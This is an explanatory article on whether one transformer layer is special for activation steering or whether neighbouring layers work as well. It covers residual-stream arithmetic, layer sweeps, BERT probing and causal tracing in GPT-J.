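# Is one layer special for steering a transformer, or do neighbouring layers work too?

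## What a layer sweep measures and why adjacent layers should behave alike

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result back to them. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for each possible next token. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

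Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. If h(ℓ) stands for the residual stream as it enters layer ℓ, and F for whatever that layer computes, then

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)).

F differs from layer to layer. It contains an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward step (an MLP), which works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream leaving a layer is the stream that entered it plus that output.

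Steering is one more addition of the same kind. While the model runs, a researcher adds a chosen vector, the steering vector, to the residual stream at some layer, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. For instance, a vector made from examples of flattery can make a model more flattering. The researcher has to pick the layer, and papers usually report the one that worked best. That layer may do something its neighbours do not, or it may just be the best of a broad range of layers, almost any of which would work.

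### Probes and steering vectors

One of two common ways to find out what information a layer holds is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations at that layer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and checks whether it is above zero. High accuracy shows that a linear rule can recover the property from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

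Steering tests use more directly, since it changes the activations and observes the output. The most common recipe for the vector is a difference in means. Take a set of examples that show a behaviour and a matched set that do not, run both through the model, and subtract the averages:

v(ℓ) = mean of h(ℓ) with the behaviour − mean of h(ℓ) without it.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built their vectors from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other does not. They recorded the residual stream at the token of the chosen answer and shuffled which answer was labelled A, so that the vector would not simply encode "A rather than B".

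The injection rule is equally short. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write it as

h ← h + αv,

where the coefficient α sets how far to push, and a negative α pushes the other way. The layer that supplied the activations is the extraction layer, and the layer where the vector goes in is the injection layer. They are usually the same layer, though nothing in the formula requires it.

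### A sweep, step by step

A layer sweep repeats the same probe or intervention at many layers. For steering, the researcher first splits the examples into three sets, for making vectors, choosing settings, and final testing. The researcher then makes a vector at every layer, injects each at several strengths, scores the outputs, and plots score against layer number. The resulting curve is called the layer profile.

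Tan and colleagues used seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5. They scored each answer as the model's logit (its raw, unnormalised score) for the option that shows the trait minus its logit for the other option. They then fitted a straight line to the average score against the multiplier and called the slope "steerability". The best layer in the sweep was 13 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and 21 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, with little variation between datasets, and they used those two layers for everything that followed.

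Testing every layer at every coefficient takes a lot of compute, so Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched in two stages. The first covered every layer, but only at coefficients of −1 and +1. The second tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each of nine layers around the best one from the first stage. Raj chose the layer with the largest sum of its best upward and best downward effects, then fixed that layer and a coefficient and tested them on new examples. Across 109 settings chosen this way, the average gain was 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the new data, so the chosen settings did not work only on the examples used to select them. Raj did not test the other layers on the new data, so this comparison does not show how well they would have worked.

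Trying several strengths matters because the ranking of layers can depend on the strength, α. In a simplified model of a transformer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a range of α where steering works and the text stays coherent. Their tests on eleven language models confirmed these predictions. Two layers compared at the same α may therefore be on opposite sides of their own peaks.

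Similarly, a layer can have a steep slope just because its vector is long. The slope measures effect per unit of the multiplier. The vector is the difference between the two means, and its length varies by layer, so one unit is a larger push at some layers than at others.

A sweep also needs a random-direction control, which injects a random vector of the same length at the same layer to measure the effect of an arbitrary disturbance. At a sensitive layer, almost any injected vector changes the output, and without the control that change can be mistaken for successful steering. Raj ran this control at the frozen settings, along with one built from the same examples with scrambled labels. Both stayed near zero, while the learned directions averaged 0.124.

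Every profile has a maximum, even when the layers are equally good and differ only by noise. The noise is considerable. Tan and colleagues found datasets in which steering moved almost half the inputs in the opposite direction from the one intended. A layer's score averages over these opposing responses, so deciding whether two neighbours truly differ requires a statistical test. A plateau is a run of adjacent layers whose effects differ by less than a stated margin. A layer is privileged if its effect exceeds that of its neighbours by a stated margin when each layer is steered with its own best vector and strength.

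### What "works next door" can mean

Suppose a vector made at layer 13 steers a model well when applied there. A claim that layer 14 "works too" can mean three things.

If a vector steers at layer 13, saying that layer 14 works too can mean that the same vector still steers when moved there unchanged (a transferred vector). It can also mean that a researcher who repeats the recipe at layer 14 with the same examples gets a vector that steers from there (a re-made vector). Or it can mean that steering from either layer changes the output by the same mechanism, through the same heads and MLPs.

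The two answers can differ. A transferred vector may fail because layer 14 represents the behaviour along a slightly different direction, while a re-made vector succeeds. Both may also succeed, but through different mechanisms. If "re-made" means the best vector anyone can find at layer 14, it must do at least as well as the transferred one, which is among the candidates. A vector re-made as a difference in means may do worse, because that method doesn't search for the best vector.

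A standard sweep computes a new steering vector at each layer, so it measures only how well each layer's own vector works at that layer. It cannot show that a single direction persists across a range of layers, and it gives weak evidence about mechanism.

### Why similarity is the default

The usual argument for a best layer, which Tan and colleagues state loosely, is that each layer captures a different level of abstraction, so steering should work best at the layer whose level matches the target concept. Even if this is right, the arithmetic of the residual stream gives a reason to expect the match to change gradually from one layer to the next.

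Add v to the stream as it enters layer ℓ. What comes out is h(ℓ) + v + F(h(ℓ) + v). For a small v, the layer's output changes by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of F, the matrix that converts a small change in a layer's input into the resulting change in its output. So the stream that enters the next layer is

h(ℓ+1) + v + Jv = h(ℓ+1) + (I + J)v,

with I the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. To first order, then, adding v at layer ℓ is the same as adding (I + J)v one layer later. Everything downstream receives the same input in both cases. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives first-order formulas of this sort for steering inside a layer and notes that the neglected terms grow with the square of the change, so halving the vector cuts the error to about a quarter.

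Strictly, h and v here should cover all token positions, because attention carries a change at one position to later ones. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) defines the operation this way and chains the Jacobians to move a vector across several layers. To move a vector to an earlier layer, it uses a pseudo-inverse, which approximates running the map backwards.

In the formula, moving v unchanged from layer ℓ to layer ℓ+1 leaves out the term Jv, which is layer ℓ's own response to v. Injecting v at ℓ+1 gives exactly the same result as injecting it at ℓ while holding layer ℓ's output at its unsteered value. A transferred vector therefore loses its effect at ℓ+1 only to the extent that the effect depended on layer ℓ's response.

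If the steering vector is recomputed at each layer as the difference in mean activations between two sets of examples, neighbouring vectors should also be similar. Since h(ℓ+1) is h(ℓ) plus layer ℓ's contribution, the vector at ℓ+1 is exactly the vector at ℓ plus the difference in layer ℓ's average contribution between the two sets. The new vector therefore resembles the old one unless that difference is large. Likewise, a probe with weights w that works at layer ℓ gives nearly the same scores at ℓ+1 unless layer ℓ adds a large component along w.

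How quickly does the resemblance fade? Assume that each layer responds to the passing vector by adding a part at right angles to it, 0.3 times as long as the vector currently is. After one layer the length has grown by a factor of √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04, and the cosine with the original v (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96. If every further addition is also at right angles to all that came before, the cosine after n layers is (1 + 0.3²)^(−n/2), which gives 0.81 after five layers and 0.65 after ten. The same formula for other response sizes:

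| Response of each layer, relative to the vector | Cosine after 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

So a layer ten steps away is a much more severe test of whether a layer is special than the next layer is. It also matters a lot which row a real model is in. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measured how injected vectors trained on reasoning tasks persist in later layers. For activations more generally, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* that individual coordinates of the residual stream show strong continuity across layers, which fits the default. But continuity of the whole stream is weaker evidence than continuity of a small vector added to it.

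In a later paper, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, the same two researchers, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), computed the exact Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Their Jacobian includes the identity, so it corresponds to I + J here. In Llama, the size of J (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the size of I + J falls from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. If J's response has on average no component along the vector itself, these ratios imply a cosine of about 0.27 after one early layer and about 0.86 after one late layer for a randomly chosen direction. The late figure is close to the 0.6 row of the table, and the early figure is beyond its last row.

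This limits the default, and I + J should not be treated as a small correction to I near the start of the network. The early figure probably overstates the problem, because in layers 0 to 4 the most amplified direction grows about a million times more than the least amplified one, so a few extreme directions dominate the average. Steering vectors are also not random directions, so they may fare better or worse. Still, a difference in behaviour between layers 2 and 3 is less surprising than one between layers 25 and 26.

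Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians together to follow a small change from its injection layer to the end of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the combined map from the first layer to the last has an effective rank of 6.7, meaning that only about seven of 4,096 directions come through with any strength. Different vectors injected at different layers can therefore produce nearly the same final change. This helps anyone who only wants the behaviour, but it also makes matching outputs poor evidence of a matching mechanism.

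### Where the default could fail

In (I + J)v, J depends on h and therefore on the prompt, so the vector at layer ℓ+1 that would exactly reproduce the effect of adding v at layer ℓ is different for every input. One fixed vector at ℓ+1 can match only the average of these vectors. The match is good if layer ℓ responds to v in much the same way on all prompts. But if its response is highly conditional, for example because an attention head moves the added information only when a question mark follows, adding v at layer ℓ may have an effect that no single vector at ℓ+1 can reproduce.

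A more systematic exception comes from Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They measured the cosine between what each pair of layers adds to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of the seven model families they tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the cosine between adjacent layers was negative, at about −0.2 on average and −0.4 at the lowest. It should be zero or positive if layers simply built on each other. Contributions two or more layers apart did not oppose each other. The opposition between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which includes the middle layers where people most often steer. It was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

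Chance does not explain the pattern, since a cosine of even −0.1 between independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would be about six standard deviations from zero. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent early in training and appeared about a fifth of the way through. It is also causal. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Earlier work had described self-repair, the tendency of later layers to compensate for a change made earlier, mostly in models that researchers had deliberately damaged, whereas this correction takes place in ordinary use.

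An injected vector enters the residual stream just as an extra contribution from the preceding layer would, so the next layer may partly cancel it. In the earlier example, if the 0.3 response has a cosine of −0.2 with v, the cosine between the result and v after one layer is 0.95, almost the same as before, and the vector loses about 1.5% of its length instead of gaining 4%. A correction of that average size hardly changes the default expectation that adjacent layers behave alike.

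However, the average hides variation between directions. Patrawala and colleagues found one set of directions that the next layer reverses one for one and a smaller set that it reinforces. For a vector lying wholly in the reversed set, (I + J)v is close to zero. The next layer would remove such a vector, so it could have an effect only through what that layer computes from it. Adjacent layers could then behave differently. A difference-in-means vector may not avoid these directions. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest that this correction is part of why steering so often needs very large coefficients, which is plausible but remains an interpretation.

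### Relative strength

Layers can also appear to differ because the push was unequal. Take a steering vector of length 10. Where the residual stream has a typical length of 50, the vector is 20% of the stream. Where the stream has a length of 150, it is 7%. This ratio, the length of the added vector over the typical length of the stream at that layer, is the relative strength. A sweep with a fixed coefficient and vectors of equal length pushes three times as hard at the first of these layers as at the second, and the profile will usually favour the first even if both are equally good places to steer. (It can also do the reverse, if 20% is already too much.)

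The stream's length mostly grows with depth. In GPT-2-XL it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of nearly five. The pattern varies between models, and in some of the GPT-Neo and Pythia models the length falls again in later layers.

The ratio matters because of layer normalisation. Before each attention step and each MLP, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length (GPT-2 also subtracts the mean), so these components respond to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length. Adding a vector at right angles to the stream turns it by 11 degrees at a relative strength of 20% and by about 4 degrees at 7%. Because the rescaled length is fixed, adding the vector also shrinks the stream's other content, by about 2% at a relative strength of 20% and by 29% at 100%.

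To remove old content, a layer would have to write its exact negative, which is hard when the layer receives only a rescaled copy of the stream. Writing new content slightly larger is easier, and the researchers who measured the stream's growth in GPT-2-XL favoured that explanation. Rescaling also makes the model's response level off under very strong steering, because once the added vector makes up nearly the whole stream, doubling it barely changes the stream's direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out the next-token probabilities that a transformer approaches in this limit.

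Several recent papers build the ratio into the injection rule. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂,

where ‖h‖ is the current length of the stream and v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. Its authors sweep α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, on the ground that one fixed coefficient would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does much the same to compare models of different sizes. Raj keeps the ordinary coefficient and reports the relative strength beside it.

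Equal relative strength is a better starting point than equal coefficients, but it does not make layers equivalent. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model with emotion directions. At layers 22 to 24, the residual stream's length was about 244 to 391, while the differences in means were only 33 to 59 long. A relative strength of 1 would have added a vector roughly seven times as long as the difference in means, which the authors expected to produce degenerate text. In a model with those proportions, a grid of relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 has only one or two useful points.

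*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a sharper case. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the stream's length was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, close to the output. The experiments scaled each push by that length, so the same coefficients produced a push 2.5 times larger at layer 24 in absolute terms. Coherence collapsed there, which the authors attribute to the larger push. But the push was the same at both layers relative to the stream. Either relative strength is the wrong measure so close to the output, where few layers remain to process the change, or something else about layer 24 caused the collapse. In both cases, the remedy is to tune the strength separately at each layer before comparing them.

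The growth of the stream usually matters little between immediate neighbours. In GPT-2-XL, a 4.5% difference in relative strength cannot produce a sharp peak at one layer, though it can tilt a profile over twenty layers. But where the stream's length jumps from 75 to 188 within two layers, lengths need checking before a peak or cliff is attributed to what the layers compute.

### A freely chosen layer in GPT-2-XL

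Activation addition, the technique that made this kind of steering popular, appeared in a 2023 post about GPT-2-XL. It builds a steering vector from only a pair of prompts. One example takes the residual stream before layer 6 for the prompt "Love", subtracts the residual stream at the same point for "Hate", and multiplies the difference by 5. Adding the result before layer 6 while the model continued "I hate you because" made the continuations affectionate.

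The injection layer was a free parameter, like the coefficient. The Love minus Hate vector was added before layer 6, a vector for dragons living in Berkeley before layer 15, Anger minus Calm before layer 20, and one that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome before layer 24. The authors say they came to use later layers for more conceptual edits. These were demonstrations, and none shows whether layer 5 or 9 would have worked as well as layer 6.

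The post does contain a sweep, though, and its results look like a plateau. The authors made a "weddings" vector at each of the 48 possible sites and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. Injecting the vector improved predictions of text about weddings at every site except the first, but before layer 9 it noticeably worsened predictions of text about shipping. From layer 10 to layer 17, it improved the wedding predictions without affecting the shipping ones. A second vector, made from the word "worst" and tested on restaurant reviews, worked best between layers 6 and 18.

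The authors kept the coefficient at 1 in both sweeps and tested other strengths only at layers 6 and 16. For Anger minus Calm, they found that the vector's length fell relative to the residual stream's in deeper layers. If the other vectors behaved likewise, the effect faded in late layers partly because the push was weaker. The plateau, which was eight layers wide on one measure and thirteen on the other, is harder to attribute to this change in relative strength.

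They also recorded an Anger minus Calm vector before layer 2 and added it before layer 20, which made some continuations angrier and left others pleasant. Scaling it up 2.9 times, to match the length of the vector recorded at layer 20, helped, but it still did not work as well as the layer-20 vector. A partial effect is about what one would expect, since in the example with a response of 0.3 per layer, the cosine between the two vectors would fall to 0.46 over eighteen layers. These results come from reading sample completions without scoring them, and they compare layers far apart, so they provide little evidence about layers 19 and 21.

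GPT-2 is also one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between adjacent layers. The profile across layers may therefore be smoother in GPT-2-XL than in Llama, Mistral, Gemma or Qwen, which most later steering work has used.

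## Grammar in BERT: what probes say about where a concept is located

Much of the habit of assigning concepts to layers comes from research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT processes a whole sentence at once, whereas GPT-2 and Llama write text from left to right. Google trained BERT mainly to predict hidden words from the words on either side. BERT-base has 12 layers and BERT-large has 24.

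Before such models, language software usually worked as a pipeline. One program labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, the next grouped the words into phrases, and later ones identified who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They trained probes on eight tasks of this kind and kept BERT's weights fixed. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT.

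### Two averages over layers

The probes read a weighted mix of all the layers:

h = γ · Σ s(ℓ) · h(ℓ).

The weights s(ℓ) are positive and sum to 1, and γ rescales the result. Training sets these weights along with the rest of the probe, so a large weight marks a layer that helped. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under the weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ).

The other measure needs a series of probes. One sees only layer 0 (the word embeddings, before any context), the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full stack. The gain from a layer is the improvement when the probe can see that layer too:

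Δ(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1.

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains, counting from layer 1:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

A concept's location is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, excluding examples it already gets right at layer 0 and those it never gets right.

On both measures, the tasks followed the traditional order, with parts of speech earliest, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in BERT-base and BERT-large.

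The two measures pointed to different layers. For many tasks in BERT-large, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many of the labels. At layer 0, the probe already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right. Someone choosing a single layer for a grammatical concept would therefore choose a different one depending on the measure, perhaps ten layers away.

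The order is also an average over sentences, and individual sentences can depart from it. In one about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the team, only after its semantic role had become clear, so a later stage of the supposed pipeline came before an earlier one.

### Three profiles with the same expected layer

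Suppose a 12-layer model in which the probe's score rises from 80 at layer 0 to 92 with all layers. Here are three ways to distribute the 12 points:

| Profile | Gains | Expected layer | Distance from a flat profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 point at every layer | 78/12 = 6.5 | 0 |
| Peaked | 6 points at layer 6, 6 at layer 7 | (36 + 42)/12 = 6.5 | 1.79 |
| Split | 6 points at layer 1, 6 at layer 12 | (6 + 72)/12 = 6.5 | 1.79 |

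An expected layer of 6.5 could come from a concept that builds up evenly through the whole network, or from one to which the middle layers contribute nothing. Because an average hides the shape of the profile, Tenney and colleagues also reported each profile's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a flat one, shown in the last column. This distinguishes flat profiles from peaked ones, but it ignores the order of the layers, so it gives the peaked and split profiles the same value. By this measure, the weights were fairly concentrated for the grammatical tasks and close to uniform for two of the semantic tasks.

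The gains are also an imperfect guide to where to steer, because they measure only new information. In the peaked profile, the probe gains nothing after layer 7, but a probe trained on layer 10 alone might also score 92, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward. The gains can therefore peak sharply even when many layers in a row each contain about the same amount of information.

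### What else changes the profile

The ranking of tasks by layer depends on the test examples as well as the model. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend's *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) repeated the expected-layer analysis on BERT-base with seven tasks and sorted the examples by how many words the probe's label spans. At every length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But the order reverses if a dataset contains long dependencies (nine words or more) and short entities (three to five). Varying the mix of lengths could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. Giving two tasks the same mix changed the gap between them by as much as 1.24 layers, which is more than the distance between neighbouring layers.

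A probe can also mislead because it is itself a trained model and may learn the task instead of reading the answer off the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 used in the real task. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

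Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, an older model whose two layers are not transformer layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. On random tags the same probe scored 71.2% and 65.2%. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores, so the second layer is more selective, by 31.4 points to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that identity alone is a strong clue to its part of speech. The two measures do not always disagree. When a simple probe had to find the word on which each word depends, the first layer led on accuracy and, narrowly, on selectivity. Still, an accuracy gap of 0.6 points between adjacent layers is too small to decide which one represents grammar better.

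*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can account for success on random tags, because the activations may help too. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. This problem matters most when comparing different kinds of probe. If the same probe runs at every layer, its capacity stays the same, so differences in control accuracy reflect the layers.

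A concept's overall score at each layer can also hide differences between the categories within it. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT on Dutch text and found roughly the same pipeline. For 85% of the words in their part-of-speech test, all 26 single-layer probes (13 for each model, including layer 0) gave the right tag, so the differences between layers came entirely from the other 1,720 words. Among those, scores for closed classes such as determiners rose until about layer 6 and then stayed level. Scores for verbs kept improving for longer than scores for nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. No single layer is therefore best for every part of speech, even within one model, and de Vries and colleagues suggest combining layers instead of selecting the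 one with the best overall score.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, went further and concluded that the evidence for a pipeline-like separation between layers is inconclusive. Their probe, GridLoc, also takes into account a token's position, the training round and the random seed. With it, they found stronger regularities than those of depth, so they doubted that layer depth is the right way to explain BERT.

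*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) still describes the pipeline reading, syntax followed by semantics, as the emerging consensus, and partially confirms it with geometric methods. A broad trend from grammar to meaning over a dozen layers can be real even if the position of any one task is uncertain by a layer or two. But with that much uncertainty, probes can't show that layer 13 is special and layer 14 is not.

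### Removing the property

All of these probes measure what a classifier can extract. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT-base uses that information. They deleted it and checked whether the model still predicted words correctly. To delete a property, they trained a linear classifier for it and removed every direction the classifier relied on from the activations. They repeated this with new classifiers, each trained on what remained, until none did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

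The results for the last layer, with the words visible to the model, were as follows (all in per cent):

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
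| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes easily detect both the start of a phrase and part of speech, but deleting the phrase-start information does no harm, while deleting part of speech lowers the model's accuracy by 32 points. The dependency row is less informative than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence.

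They also removed properties at each layer in turn. With the words visible, a probe could read part of speech almost equally well at every layer, with over 80% accuracy. Yet removing it did the most damage at layer 11, where word prediction fell 41 points further than in the random control. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. In both conditions, the pattern of probe accuracy across layers differed from the pattern of damage caused by removal.

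That peak also needs some caution. With the words visible, later layers largely restored part-of-speech information after it was removed from any of the first seven layers. Probe accuracy finished 6 to 13 points below normal in those cases, compared with 17 to 46 points after removal in the second half. An early layer may therefore look unimportant because later layers restore what was removed, and layer 11 may look crucial partly because only one layer is left to do so. The method also removes only the information a linear classifier can find, along with anything correlated with it.

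### Plateaus in decoder models

People usually steer decoder models, which write text from left to right. Probes find grammar in these models as readily as in BERT, but it is less neatly arranged. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues that found grammatical features throughout GPT-2's layers, in a pattern that varied with sentence complexity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reviews research on Llama and OLMo in which the shift to abstract features comes earlier than in older models, and intermediate layers are often more useful for other tasks than the last ones. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) checked 147 probing studies of syntax in various kinds of language models, and 85% of them reported recovering the information they looked for.

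Controls have improved since 2019. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning correct its answer when researchers patch them in. States from early in the reasoning do this more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

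*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) goes directly from a plateau in probe accuracy to steering. It used 100 mildly awkward requests, such as one for a message with an unkind premise. Llama 3.3 70B had answered 58 of them and asked a clarifying question about the other 42. A linear probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, at every fourth of the 80 layers. Its accuracy, adjusted so that chance is 0.5, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

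Two controls support the plateau. From layer 16 onward, the probe scored higher than in all 200 repetitions with shuffled labels. The same probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which had not produced the responses, reached 0.72, so the ambiguity of the prompts accounts for part of the score but probably not all of it. The peak of 0.866 means little because, with 42 and 58 examples in the two groups, a score of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.036, nearly as large as the whole range of the plateau.

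Jalal-Kamali steered with a difference-in-means vector at layer 40 rather than at the peak, reasoning that this leaves half the network to act on the change. The paper describes layer 40 as the middle of the plateau, though it is near the early end. On 50 held-out requests, the rate of clarifying questions rose from 40% to 86% with the strongest positive steering and fell to 0% with the strongest negative steering. The text stayed fluent at both extremes, even though the steering vector was about as long as the residual stream vector.

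Injecting the vector at layer 40 clearly works, but the paper tried no other layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether layer 36 or 60 would have worked as well. The probe skipped layers 39 and 41. The paper's random-direction control was for a different experiment, which removed the layer-40 direction from all 80 layers at once and cut the rate of clarifying questions by more than half. That is good evidence that the model uses the direction somewhere, but it doesn't show where.

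Within the plateau, steering is least likely to work in the late layers. Because the residual stream carries information forward, a probe at layer 76 may be detecting a result that the model already used thirty layers earlier. A vector added at layer 76 also has only a few layers left to change the output.

If a linear probe with plenty of data scores at chance at some layer, the two sets of examples have nearly the same average there, and a difference-in-means vector computed at that layer would be mostly noise. A vector transferred from another layer could still work there, because an early layer that does not yet contain a property may pass the injected vector on to later layers that respond to it. Probe accuracy across layers can therefore narrow down where to compute a vector, but finding where to inject it requires testing injections at each layer. Studies of emotion directions have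 directly compared probe accuracy and steering effect across layers.

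## Facts in GPT-J: causal tracing compared with editing at each layer

Causal tracing intervenes on a model's activations to locate factual knowledge, such as the city in which a landmark stands, whereas probes show what a classifier can read from a layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and used it to choose the layer whose weights they would edit to change a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the traced layers were the best ones to edit by rewriting facts at nine layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

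### Three runs of the same prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2-XL completes with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
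3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The rest of the network then computes as usual.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it recovers:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle, noise).

Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2-XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The largest average recovery from restoring a single residual-stream vector was 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject. Restoring vectors in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model's output is computed from there.

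The result at layer 15 also reflects the earlier layers, because the residual stream there contains everything they wrote at that token. Isolating one layer's contribution requires restoring only what its MLP or attention step adds. When Meng and colleagues did this one layer at a time, the effects were generally negligible, so they restored the MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers together, from four below the centre to five above it. The largest average effect was 6.6 points, with the window centred on layer 17. Attention at the same token reached 1.6 points, which suggests that recall happens mostly in the MLPs.

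### How a window changes the profile

Restoring ten layers at once makes the effect measurable, but it also changes the shape of the layer profile. Suppose that effects add up, and that layers 10 to 19 each contribute one unit and the others nothing. The window centred on layer 14 covers all ten and scores 10, those centred on 13 and 15 score 9, and the score keeps falling by one with each further step. The profile has a single peak even though the ten layers contribute equally. If only layer 14 contributes, every window that includes it scores the same, so the profile is flat for windows centred on layers 9 to 18. A five-layer window has the same effect on a smaller scale, since adjacent windows still share four of their five layers.

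*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that restoring several layers jointly typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than restoring them singly and summing the results. With single layers, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak, and it became more pronounced as the window widened. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how a vision-language model reads bar charts, interprets a larger window effect as accumulated recovery, not as evidence that every layer in the window does the same thing.

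Windows also distort the tracing results near the ends of the network. A ten-layer window centred on layer 1 has almost no layers below its centre to restore, so it covers about half as many layers as one centred on layer 5. Hase and colleagues found that this favours layer 5 over layers 1 to 4. When they narrowed the window, the peaks for individual facts moved towards the first and last layers.

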